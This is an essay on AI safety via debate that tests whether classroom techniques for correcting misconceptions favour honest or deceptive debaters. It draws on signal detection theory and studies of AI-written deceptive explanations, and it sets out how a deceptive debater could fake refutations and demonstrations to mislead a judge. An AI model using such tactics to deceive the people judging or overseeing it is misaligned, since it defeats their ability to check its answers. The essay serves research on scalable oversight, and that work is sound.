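# Do techniques for correcting misconceptions help truthful debaters more than deceptive ones?

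## What would count as an advantage for the honest debater?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to reward good behaviour in AI systems when people cannot efficiently check it themselves. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell how the code will run by reading it.

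*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can follow each step once a debater raises it.

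The method rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues show that honest play wins in theory if the judge is good enough, and they leave experiments to determine whether people are good enough. In their proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign the sides. An honest debater then argues for the true answer, and a deceptive debater argues for one it knows to be false. That knowledge matters because a debater that sincerely believes the false answer could defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer with no opponent to reply.

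### When the truth sounds wrong

Irving and colleagues ask what happens if a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. People tend to rate an argument by how well it fits their existing beliefs rather than by its logic, which is called belief bias. A debate also follows only one line of argument. The deceptive debater can simply agree with the judge, but the honest debater's line may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

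A small experiment in the same paper shows how a deceiver benefits from errors in one direction. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which judged the debate from those pixels alone. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels and so could not show the blank spot that rules out an 8.

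Language models can err in the same lopsided way when they are given a false belief to start from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates about little-known technologies and instructed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a correct or a mistaken general view of each topic. Reading the debates raised the judge's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the correct view and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also starting from the mistaken view, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Human judges, about half of whom started with the wrong general belief, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. A judge's false starting belief can therefore put the honest debater at a large disadvantage, though not always a decisive one, and the size of that disadvantage depends a good deal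 on who is judging.

Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to change the judge's belief bias directly. They think this would help if reducing the bias is easier than amplifying it and would hurt otherwise, but they do not say which is easier.

### Three techniques from the classroom

Science teachers deal with wrong starting beliefs every day, and an honest debater could borrow their methods.

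Refutation framing states a belief, calls it a misconception, and explains what is supposedly true instead. It is usually thought to work because naming the old belief brings it to mind alongside the new information, so the reader can compare the two (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*). A false refutation has the same form but targets a true belief.

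A staged prediction failure gets someone to commit to a prediction and then shows an outcome that contradicts it. The classroom version is predict-observe-explain. In Keogh, Dabell and Naylor's *Predict Observe Explain*, learners predict an event, justify the prediction, describe what they see, and then try to explain it.

A bridging analogy is an intermediate case that links something the judge already understands, the anchor, to the disputed case. *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies* reports work with 40 high-school students who denied that a table pushes up on a book lying on it. The anchor was a hand pressing on a spring, because the spring plainly pushes back. The bridge was a book on a flexible table, which led to the disputed case of a book on a solid table.

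None of these procedures includes a step for checking whether the target belief is false. A classroom teacher has settled that beforehand, but a debate judge still has to decide it.

### The balloon and the ball

A closed car has a helium balloon tied to the floor and a ball hanging from the roof on a string. When the car accelerates forward, the ball swings back but the balloon moves forward. Most people expect both to move toward the back.

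Lecturers have long used the balloon to surprise students. Clemson University's *Helium Balloon in Accelerated Box* calls the result counterintuitive and advises lecturers to take a vote before running the demonstration. Rutgers University's *Balloon / Apple Cart (Accelerometer)* puts a helium balloon and a hanging object in one clear box on wheels, so that a single push sends them in opposite directions.

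How Everything Works, a physics website, gives the same explanation for both objects, based on the air in the car. As the car speeds up, the air inside lags slightly and piles up toward the rear. A helium balloon has much less mass than the air it displaces, so the compressed air pushes it forward. The ball is far denser than air, so that push is too weak to carry it along. It lags behind the car until its string tilts enough to pull it forward, which looks to a passenger like a swing to the back.

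An honest debater arguing about the balloon might tell the judge that many people think it drifts backward, but that this is a misconception, because the heavier air crowds to the rear and pushes the balloon to the front. A deceptive debater arguing about the ball might say that many people think it swings backward, but that this is a misconception, because the string ties the ball to the roof and so the ball leans the way the car is going. The two speeches look much alike to a judge who knows no mechanics, because each names a common belief, calls it a myth and offers a physical reason.

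A judge who accepts both speeches gets the balloon right and the ball wrong, and a judge who rejects both does the reverse. Either way, the judge scores one out of two without having distinguished a true refutation from a false one.

### Persuasion and sensitivity

A technique can therefore succeed by making judges more willing to accept whatever the speaker claims, or by making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, provides a way to measure the second ability, which is called sensitivity.

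Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, explain why a count of correct acceptances is not enough. Someone who calls every news story real will classify all the real stories correctly. The count has to go together with the rate at which the same person accepts false stories. Applied to debate, the hit rate H is the share of true refutations that judges accept, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false refutations that they accept. The measure of sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

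d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. If judges accept true and false refutations equally often, d' is 0.

Suppose judges accept 70% of true refutations and 60% of false ones when the debaters speak plainly. Both debaters then learn a more polished form of refutation, and the figures rise to 85% and 78%.

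- Before: d' = z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.524 − 0.253 = 0.27
- After: d' = z(0.85) − z(0.78) = 1.036 − 0.772 = 0.26

The honest debater gained 15 points, but the deceptive debater gained 18, so sensitivity hardly changed. The judges lowered their threshold, the amount of apparent truth they require before they accept a claim. Batailler and colleagues measure this threshold with a second index, c, which is minus the average of z(H) and z(FA). In this example c drops from −0.39 to −0.90, and a lower value means that judges accept claims more readily.

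The truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds with true claims than with false ones, other things equal, shrinks from 10 points to 7. If half of the refutations are true, the judges' overall accuracy falls from 55% to 53.5%. If the technique had favoured honesty, for example by raising acceptance of true refutations to 85% while leaving acceptance of false ones at 60%, d' would have risen from 0.27 to 0.78 and accuracy to 62.5%.

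Some AI judges already lean toward accepting answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, sorted their judges' mistakes into accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Accepting wrong answers made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 conditions they reviewed. A technique that further lowered such judges' threshold for accepting an answer would add to their most common kind of mistake.

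### How often intuition is wrong

Accuracy can also rise while sensitivity stays at zero, which makes the teaching techniques hard to evaluate. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish sensitivity and the general threshold from the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views. In a debate over a counterintuitive truth, this tendency is the judge's pull toward the intuitive answer. All three classroom techniques aim to weaken that pull, which they can do whether or not the intuition is correct.

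Take judges who follow their intuition on 70% of questions, regardless of whether it is right. A technique that always favours the counterintuitive side brings this down to 50%. Write f for the share of questions on which judges follow intuition, and w for the share on which intuition is wrong. Judges are correct when they follow a right intuition or abandon a wrong one, so

accuracy = f(1 − w) + (1 − f)w

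If intuition is wrong on 70% of the questions, accuracy is 42% without the technique (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) and 50% with it. If intuition is wrong on 30% of the questions, accuracy is 58% without the technique (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the technique lowers it to 50%.

| Share of questions on which intuition is wrong | Accuracy without the technique | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 50% |
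| 30% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% | 50% |

The rows differ only in their mix of questions. In every row, the judges pick the counterintuitive answer 30% of the time without the technique and 50% with it, whether or not that answer is true, so d' is always 0. The technique makes their choices random, which is more accurate than following an intuition that is usually wrong.

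The bottom row shows a trial that uses only real misconceptions. Accuracy rises by 20 points, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence that the technique helps the truth. But the trial contains no false refutations, so it yields no false-alarm rate, which is needed along with the hit rate to calculate d' or a truth advantage. Much of the classroom evidence has this limit. Danielson and colleagues pooled 76 studies and found a consistent benefit from refutation texts over other texts, but the studies tested corrections of scientific misconceptions. They are good evidence that the format changes minds, but they don't test whether it would change minds less when the supposed myth is true.

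This problem has already come up in research on misinformation. Bad News is an online game meant to "inoculate" players against false stories by having them practise the tricks used to spread them. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* recounts that Basol and colleagues showed participants both true and false tweets but left the true ones out of their report. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham later included the true tweets when they reanalysed that experiment with four other data sets. They found that the interventions had changed response bias (how readily people called items true, whether or not they were) but not sensitivity (how well people told true from false). In new data reported in *Mixed News*, players also grew more reluctant to call tweets true, with little if any gain in telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025),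 likewise found no evidence that players got better at telling true Indian news headlines from fake ones.

A fair test of a debating technique has to give it to both sides and include questions on which intuition is right. It also has to match those questions carefully with the ones on which intuition is wrong. For example, many passengers have seen something like a ball hanging from a car's mirror swing backward when the car speeds up, but few have watched a helium balloon in the same car. If judges resist a false refutation about the ball more than a true one about the balloon, the reason may be that they remember seeing something similar to the ball, and the technique may have given the honest debater no advantage.

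*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test, but it studies rhetorical tricks instead of teaching methods. The researchers had AI debaters generate 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring claim. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way, so this figure applies to tricks selected for their effect. Their main analysis also fits a single shift for both kinds of accuser, so it can't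 show whether the tricks work better for the side accusing the real culprit. Estimating a separate shift for each kind would answer that.

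## Does refutation framing work when the "myth" is true?

A refutation text brings the old belief to mind alongside the correction, a step psychologists call co-activation. According to *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions* (Rich, Van Loon and colleagues), the reader then connects the correction and its explanation to what they already know. When the topic comes up again, the old belief and the correction compete, and the reader settles on one of them. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) adds that co-activation helps the reader notice the conflict between the two, which is also thought to help people revise their beliefs.

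Little of this seems to require the correction to be true. Co-activation needs only a belief the judge holds and a claim that contradicts it, so the false refutation about the ball in the accelerating car can produce it just as well as the true one about the balloon. Noticing the conflict doesn't depend on truth either, because the two claims conflict whichever one is right.

Truth is more likely to matter when the judge tries to fit the explanation in with other knowledge. Unlike a true explanation of the ball, a false one must conflict with something else that happens in the car. A judge who remembers being pressed back into the seat may doubt the deceptive debater's claim that the string carries the ball forward. But the same memory counts against the true explanation of the balloon. Judges can check an explanation only against what they already know, and a counterintuitive truth fits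 that knowledge badly.

Much also depends on whether the reader believes the correction. In Rich and colleagues' first experiment, 62 students judged 30 statements, many of them common misconceptions, such as the idea that red enrages bulls. A computer program told them which answers were wrong, and about half of the students also received short explanations, for example that bulls cannot see red and charge because the matador looks like a threat. A week later, students who had received explanations correctly answered 74% of the questions they had originally got wrong, compared with 43% for the others. They had also rated the feedback more believable, at 68 out of 100 on average against 49, and this greater belief accounted for part of the benefit.

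In a second experiment, the students who found the explanations more believable were not significantly more likely to remember the right answer. Having some explanation may therefore matter more than how convincing it seems, although only 23 students gave these ratings. All the feedback in both experiments was accurate, so neither experiment shows whether a plausible explanation of a falsehood would have worked as well.

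### Refutations of real misconceptions

Honest refutations work on many subjects. The benefit Danielson and colleagues found in their meta-analysis extends from physics and chemistry to climate change, evolution and vaccines, according to Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation*.

The effect can also last for at least a couple of weeks. In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller had 95 students each read three refutation texts and three expository texts about six common science misconceptions. The expository texts were nearly identical to the refutation texts but left out the statement that named and rejected the misconception.

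| | Before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions endorsed, refutation texts | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Misconceptions endorsed, expository texts | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to give up the misconception. Each extra point on a five-point surprise scale was associated with nearly three times the odds of doing so immediately, and nearly twice the odds two weeks later. But surprise doesn't show that a text is true, because a false refutation of a reader's firm, correct belief could also be very surprising.

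The order of a correction's parts seems to matter less. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment, 588 Americans read an article containing climate misinformation and then one of three corrections. One put the myth first, one put the fact first, and one gave only the facts. Average scores for general beliefs about climate change were 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 on a five-point scale, too close to show a difference. But the myth-first readers gave lower estimates of how many climate scientists agree that people cause global warming. After four experiments, the researchers concluded that order made little difference as long as a correction contained the key ingredients. A debate rule about the order of a refutation would therefore probably do little to hinder a deceptive debater.

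### Warnings about accurate news

The simplest way to attack a true belief is to warn people that their information is unreliable, without explaining why. Psychologists studying eyewitness memory found that a mistaken warning can lead people to reject accurate information. They call this the tainted truth effect.

An online experiment in April 2017 tested for the same effect in political news. The 434 American participants watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about the speeches. Some read an accurate article, some read one with errors, and others read one too vague to help. Some readers in each group then saw a warning that part of the article was inaccurate. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test on 20 facts from the video.

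Without a warning, readers of the accurate article answered 72% to 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% for readers of the vague article. The false warning lowered scores by 8.4 percentage points on nine of the questions (p = 0.02). On the other eleven, it lowered them by 4.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Readers of the accurate article also chose "none of the answers are correct" 15% of the time after the warning, compared with 7% without it.

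The same warning helped somewhat when the article did contain errors. People gave the article's wrong answers to 25% of the relevant questions instead of 33%. Their correct answers rose from 46% to 52%, though this change narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit was about as large as the harm to readers of an accurate article.

These participants could not rewatch the video to check the warning. They also had no specific claim to examine, because the warning didn't identify the supposed errors or offer a different account. A refutation does both, which could make it more persuasive but also gives a judge more to test.

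### Fact-checks that call true headlines false

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied verdicts on specific claims. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse with the true headlines. It confirmed only three, was unsure about 13 and called four false.

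Those four mistakes created an accidental test of false refutation. The share of people who believed the four headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among participants who had to view the fact-checks than in a control group without them (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief for the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT labelled correctly. Fewer people may have believed those headlines to begin with, which would have left less room for belief to fall. The comparison was exploratory, and four headlines are too few to estimate how large the effect would be for other headlines.

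Overall, the AI fact-checks did not significantly change people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people, which were accurate, improved it by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines by about 16 points. Belief in false headlines changed little. A judge who hears only refutations would not get this support for true claims.

### Explanations for a wrong verdict

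ChatGPT was meant to give the right verdict, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, deliberately had a model argue for wrong ones. They used GPT-3, a model family introduced in 2020, to complete the sentences "This is FALSE because…" and "This is TRUE because…" for news headlines and trivia statements, so each statement had one honest explanation and one deceptive one.

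One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The deceptive explanation was that he had visited only troops in Germany who might later go to Poland. This is a short false refutation, since it rejects the belief and suggests how someone could have come to hold it.

About half of the experiment's 1,192 participants rated headlines, and the rest rated trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw the AI's explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines.

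Honest and false refutations opened with the same words, so the results come close to a direct comparison of the two. After the AI argued that a trivia statement was false, the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply an average final rating of 2.27 for false statements and 2.25 for true ones. The false refutations therefore left true statements looking about as doubtful as false ones. For headlines, the average ratings were 1.61 for false ones and 2.36 for true ones, so people still found the true headlines more believable.

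Most of this effect came from the verdict alone. When the AI called a true headline false without explanation, the average rating was 2.61, and adding an explanation lowered it by another quarter of a point. For trivia, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict had no significant further effect. People may have deferred to a source they took to be a fact-checker, whatever reasons it gave.

### Are deceptive explanations more persuasive?

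Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be the reason, as with the spread of false news. But the difference may largely reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much further when an honest explanation confirms the doubt.

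We can estimate the starting ratings from the final ratings and the average size of the changes if we assume that people who changed their rating moved toward the AI's verdict. The last column below shows each average change divided by the distance from the estimated starting rating to the end of the scale that the AI argued for.

| AI's explanation | Headline | Estimated starting rating | Final rating | Average change | Share of possible change |
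|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is FALSE because…" | False | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 39% |
| "This is FALSE because…" | True | 3.30 | 2.36 | 0.94 | 41% |
| "This is TRUE because…" | True | 3.23 | 3.77 | 0.54 | 31% |
| "This is TRUE because…" | False | 1.96 | 2.64 | 0.68 | 22% |

False refutations of true headlines lowered ratings by 0.94 points, compared with 0.39 for honest refutations of false headlines. But the true headlines also started more than twice as far from the bottom of the scale, so their ratings had more room to fall. Relative to that room, the two kinds of refutation were about equally effective. These figures are rough, but the two estimates of each starting point agree closely.

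The table follows the paper's main text, which labels the changes as those for true and false headlines. An appendix labels the same columns "trivia" and "headlines". This appears to be a mistake, because the two columns together contain 6,000 observations, the number of headline ratings that came with explanations.

The calculation provides no evidence that refutation framing favours the truth, but it also weakens the idea that lies are especially persuasive. Using the format for every headline would have shrunk the difference between true and false ones from about 1.3 points to 0.75.

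### Does bad logic give a false refutation away?

An honest debater might hope that a deceiver's reasoning will contain a visible gap. To examine this, Danry and colleagues sorted explanations into logically valid and invalid ones. They counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, so a false explanation could still be valid.

Invalid explanations were less credible when the AI argued that a false headline was true (a difference of 0.35 points in the model, p = 0.02). They did not significantly protect true headlines that the AI called false (p = 0.13). The second case is the false refutation, so this experiment gives little reason to expect readers to reject false refutations for their poor logic. This may be because it is easier to cast doubt on a headline than to establish it. For instance, learning that a poll had partisan funding may make a reader suspicious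 even if it doesn't prove the poll wrong.

The design may also have removed an advantage that honest debaters usually have. The researchers discarded explanations until the honest and deceptive sets contained roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid ones. This is a cleaner test of the format, but in a real debate the honest side may be able to find a larger number of sound arguments.

GPT-3 also wrote some poor explanations for the honest side. As evidence that Anthony Fauci had not won the Nobel Peace Prize, it wrote that Barack Obama had won in 2009, which doesn't rule out Fauci winning in another year. A current model could write much better explanations for both the honest side and the false one.

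The trivia materials also contain some labelling errors. A figure in the 2024 version by Danry and colleagues lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the correct explanation that the box is bright orange. The full list of materials codes the statement as false, so the error is probably confined to the figure. The same list seems to reverse the honest and deceptive verdicts for an item about where Bugatti makes its cars. One wrong item among 28 is unlikely to explain the overall result, but it makes the close match between 2.27 and 2.25 less exact than it looks.

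### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tested full refutation texts in one fixed format on both true and false beliefs. Mason and Geller had some of the material for such a test, because their students judged six true statements alongside the six misconceptions. But the true statements were filler, and no text argued against them.

A suitable trial could extend their design by using perhaps 20 misconceptions and 20 true beliefs that people hold equally often and with equal confidence. Danry and colleagues' headlines don't meet this condition, because the false ones included stories that few people would believe, such as Dick Cheney's execution at Guantánamo Bay, so an honest refutation would have hardly any misconception to correct.

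For every belief, the researchers would prepare two texts arguing that it was wrong. One would use refutation framing, and the other would make the same case without naming the belief or calling it a misconception. Each participant would read some texts of each kind, then judge all the beliefs immediately and again two weeks later. The beliefs would have to be harmless, since some participants would spend those two weeks misinformed.

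To tell whether refutation framing favours the honest debater, we should compare how much it adds to a plain text's persuasiveness when the belief it targets is false and when it is true. Suppose plain texts persuade 50% of readers to give up a misconception and 45% to give up a true belief. Refutation framing helps both debaters equally if it raises both figures by 15 points, but it favours the honest one if it raises the first by 15 points and the second by only 5.

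Detecting that 10-point difference would take about 785 judgments for each combination of text and belief, or roughly 3,140 altogether, assuming persuasion rates near 50% and the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. The study would actually need more, because judgments by the same person or about the same belief tend to be alike. For comparison, Mason and Geller's students made 570 judgments about misconceptions in each test.

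Running the trial in two versions would also help. In the first, the honest and deceptive texts would be equally logical, which isolates the effect of the format. In the second, writers on each side would use the best arguments they could find. If the honest side had an advantage only in the second version, it would come from having better arguments available, and refutation framing would have contributed little.

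### Readers who heard no opponent

A supporter of debate can fairly object that everyone shown a false refutation in these experiments heard only one side, which put them closer to a judge in consultancy than to one in debate. They also had less reason for suspicion than a debate judge, who knows that the two debaters disagree. Danry and colleagues told participants only afterwards that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive.

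An opponent could supply knowledge that these readers lacked. In the car example, the honest debater could point out that a loose object on the dashboard also slides backward, and ask why a string would make the ball do the opposite. In the headline experiment, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

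An experiment on water fluoridation offers limited evidence on what happens when people read both sides. Washington State University reports that 152 students read one article claiming that fluoridation is harmful and another presenting the scientific consensus that it is safe. The students who did worst read the false article first and then a correct article that gave just the facts. Those whose correct article refuted the false claims held fewer misconceptions, whether they read it before or after the false one. This supports giving the honest side a refutation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the deceptive side used refutation framing too, because only the correct article's format varied.

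## Can a deceiver stage a prediction failure?

A refutation consists only of words, so a deceptive debater can write one against any belief. A staged prediction failure also needs an event that contradicts the judge's prediction, and no such event should occur if the judge's belief is true. Honest debaters therefore have some reason to prefer staging a prediction failure to writing a refutation, but that reason is weaker the more of the procedure a deceiver can imitate.

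### Predicting, observing and explaining

According to *Physics Magic*, an article on teaching with conjuring tricks, students who predict an outcome have to make their preconception explicit, and they usually start to care whether they will be right. If the outcome differs from their prediction, they are more likely to notice the conflict and learn from it. The article recommends magic tricks because they can create the same conflict. A trick can do this even though the audience misunderstands what it has seen.

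People get evidence from an observation only if they register what happened. *Improving students' understanding of rotating frames of reference using videos* (2019) describes correct observation as a prerequisite for learning the concept behind a demonstration.

A judge needs an explanation to connect the outcome to a wider claim. If a balloon moves forward in an accelerating car, for example, the judge needs to know why before drawing conclusions about other objects. In a classroom, the teacher typically provides that explanation, but in a debate it comes from a debater who may be lying.

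*Classroom demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) measured what the prediction adds to a demonstration. The study involved 133 introductory physics students, whose small sections covered seven demonstrations over a semester. In one, a metal block sits in the middle of a light plank with a scale under each end, and both scales read the same. When the demonstrator moves the block directly over the right-hand scale, that scale carries the whole weight and the other reads zero.

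The researchers rotated the sections through four conditions. Each week, some sections skipped the demonstration, some watched it and heard an explanation, some also recorded a prediction beforehand, and some did all of this and discussed the result with classmates. At the end of the semester, 122 students predicted and explained what would happen in the same seven situations.

| Condition | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
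|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched the demonstration could explain the physics no better than students who hadn't seen it. Students who also predicted the outcome did significantly better than those who hadn't seen it, and predicting took two extra minutes.

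The evidence that predicting beats watching is weaker, because the published significance tests compare each condition only with seeing no demonstration. If we treat every answer as independent, the differences between them could be due to chance (p is about 0.11 for outcomes and 0.18 for explanations). If we combine the two groups that predicted, the gain over watching is clearer for outcomes, at 79% against 70% (p is about 0.01), but the gain for explanations could still be due to chance (p is about 0.07).

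The table also shows that even in the most successful condition, only 32% of answers fully explained the outcome, though 82% gave it correctly. Many people who know what happens in a demonstration don't know why, so they may accept a deceiver's false explanation of it.

### Remembering the wrong outcome

Students who had watched a demonstration without predicting its outcome got the outcome wrong 30% of the time on a test at the end of the semester, compared with 18% for those who had also predicted and discussed it. Some students had probably forgotten the demonstration and worked out an answer from scratch, since the test did not mention that they had seen these situations in class.

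At least one student remembered something that never happened. In *Classroom Demonstrations*, the slides for a later talk, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2006) quote a student who answered that, wherever the block sits on the plank, "As demonstrated in lecture, both scales will read 10N". They explain that people rebuild a memory when they recall it and fill the gaps from their own idea of how things work.

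*Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) describes a more direct test of observation, in which Miller and colleagues used 22 physics demonstrations at two universities and collected students' reports within a day. About 18% of the reports from students who had made a prediction did not match what had happened, but these students could have either seen the demonstration wrongly or remembered it wrongly. Students who made predictions gave more accurate reports than those who did not, and this was true even of students who predicted correctly. Surprise can't explain the benefit for that group, so predicting may also help by making people pay attention.

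Miller and colleagues also found that students who already understood the concept were more likely to observe and remember the outcome correctly. This is a problem for an honest debater demonstrating a counterintuitive truth, because the judges who most need the demonstration are the most likely to observe or remember it incorrectly. A recording the judge can replay would help.

### Four ways to fake it

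The easiest method is to invent the outcome. A deceptive debater can ask the judge which way the ball in the accelerating car will swing and, after the judge answers correctly, claim that it swung forward in a recent test.

If the judge insists on seeing the test, the deceiver can rig the apparatus. A magnet hidden in the dashboard could pull a steel ball forward on camera.

A deceiver can also show a genuine outcome that is irrelevant to the disputed claim. Suppose the judge predicts that both the balloon and the ball will move backward. The deceiver plays an unedited video of the balloon moving forward, points out that the judge's intuition was wrong, and claims that it is wrong about the ball too. But the balloon moves forward only because it is lighter than air. By the same reasoning, the ball will swing back because it is heavier than air.

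A judge who doesn't know that explanation can go wrong without reasoning badly. Suppose the judge is considering three ideas about what happens when a car speeds up:

| Idea | Balloon | Ball | Probability before the video | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves back | Back | Back | 70% | 0% |
| Things lighter than air move forward, heavier things move back | Forward | Back | 10% | 33% |
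| Everything attached to the car moves forward | Forward | Forward | 20% | 67% |

The video rules out the first idea, and the other two keep their relative odds of one to two, so the judge's confidence that the ball swings back drops from 80% to 33%. The video is real, and the judge calculates correctly from those starting probabilities, but ends up further from the truth because the video removed a bad reason for a correct belief.

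The result depends on how plausible the true explanation seemed beforehand. If the second idea had started at 20% and the third at 10%, the judge would still have been 67% confident that the ball swings back. An honest opponent could therefore limit the damage by explaining buoyancy, and undo it by asking for a video that shows the ball and the balloon in the same car.

Finally, the deceiver can show a relevant outcome and explain it wrongly. In *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018), a performer correctly identified which of a lecturer's hands held a coin four times out of four, in front of 90 psychology students. He claimed to be using psychology, including tiny facial expressions and muscle movements, but he used a conjuring device to find out where the coin was.

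Afterwards the students believed more strongly that he had used such skills and that the skills would work in other situations. Their belief in the underlying psychological principles did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group that missed the performance, so answering the questions both before and after it may account for some of the increase.

The researchers had told a randomly chosen half of the students that the performer belonged to a magic association and the other half that he belonged to a psychology association. This made no significant difference to how they explained his success. In another experiment, reviewed in *Conjuring cognition*, about a third of the students told to expect a magician still decided that he was psychic. A general warning that a debater may be lying might therefore do little to protect a judge who has just watched an impressive demonstration.

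### Draining water at the equator

At some tourist sites on the equator, a presenter drains a basin of water on the line and then a few metres to either side of it. The water runs straight down on the line, turns one way to the north, and the other way to the south. The presenter may attribute this to the Coriolis effect, by which the Earth's rotation deflects moving air and water in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. A visitor who rightly expected no difference between the basins sees that prediction fail.

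In *Flushing out an equatorial fraud*, the astronomer Phil Plait analyses a video of one of these shows. He says the presenter poured the water in to the left of the drain hole south of the line, which set it turning clockwise. North of the line, the presenter poured it in to the right, which set it turning counterclockwise. The water on the equator had probably stood long enough to become still. Plait says he could get the same results in Boulder, Colorado, at 40 degrees north.

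The Coriolis effect is far too weak to produce what the tourists see. The Conversation's *Does the direction water rotates down the drain depend on which hemisphere* explains this with the Rossby number, which compares a fluid's own motion with the Earth's rotation. The number is around 1 for a hurricane, where both matter, and more than 10,000 for a sink, where the Earth's rotation hardly matters.

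The effect is also weakest at the equator. The deflection of horizontally moving water is proportional to the sine of the latitude, so five metres from the equator it is roughly 800,000 times weaker than in Boulder, where it is already too weak to determine which way an ordinary sink drains.

The trick works partly because it imitates a real effect. Nautilus' *Watch Water Levitate, Flow Up, Swirl the Wrong Way* describes a pair of videos, one from each hemisphere, in which careful experimenters got the Earth's rotation to control how water drained. A tourist who looks up the Coriolis effect will therefore find true statements that seem to support the presenter. But the real effect requires extremely still water, and according to Scientific American's *Does Water Flowing down a Drain Spin Differently Depending on the Hemisphere?*, leftover currents can take more than a day to die away.

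Visible precautions can make a staged demonstration more convincing. A visitor writing for DW, the German broadcaster, recalls that the presenter calmed the water and put a flower in it before letting it drain, and that the visitors were "baffled". This looks like a safeguard against unwanted currents, but a few moments of calming isn't enough to remove them, because the water may need to stand for a day.

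*Flushing Toilets South of the Equator* (University of Illinois Physics Van, 2013) calls the manipulation extremely transparent, and it is to someone who knows to watch the pouring, but most visitors watch the drain. They could expose the trick by pouring the water themselves or by asking the presenter to pour from the other side. They could also compare shows in different countries, since The Conversation found videos in which water north of the equator turned in opposite directions, but a visitor at a single site can't do this. One contributor to the online discussion *Debunked* saw the trick in 1996 and retold the story for years.

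### Uri Geller without his own props

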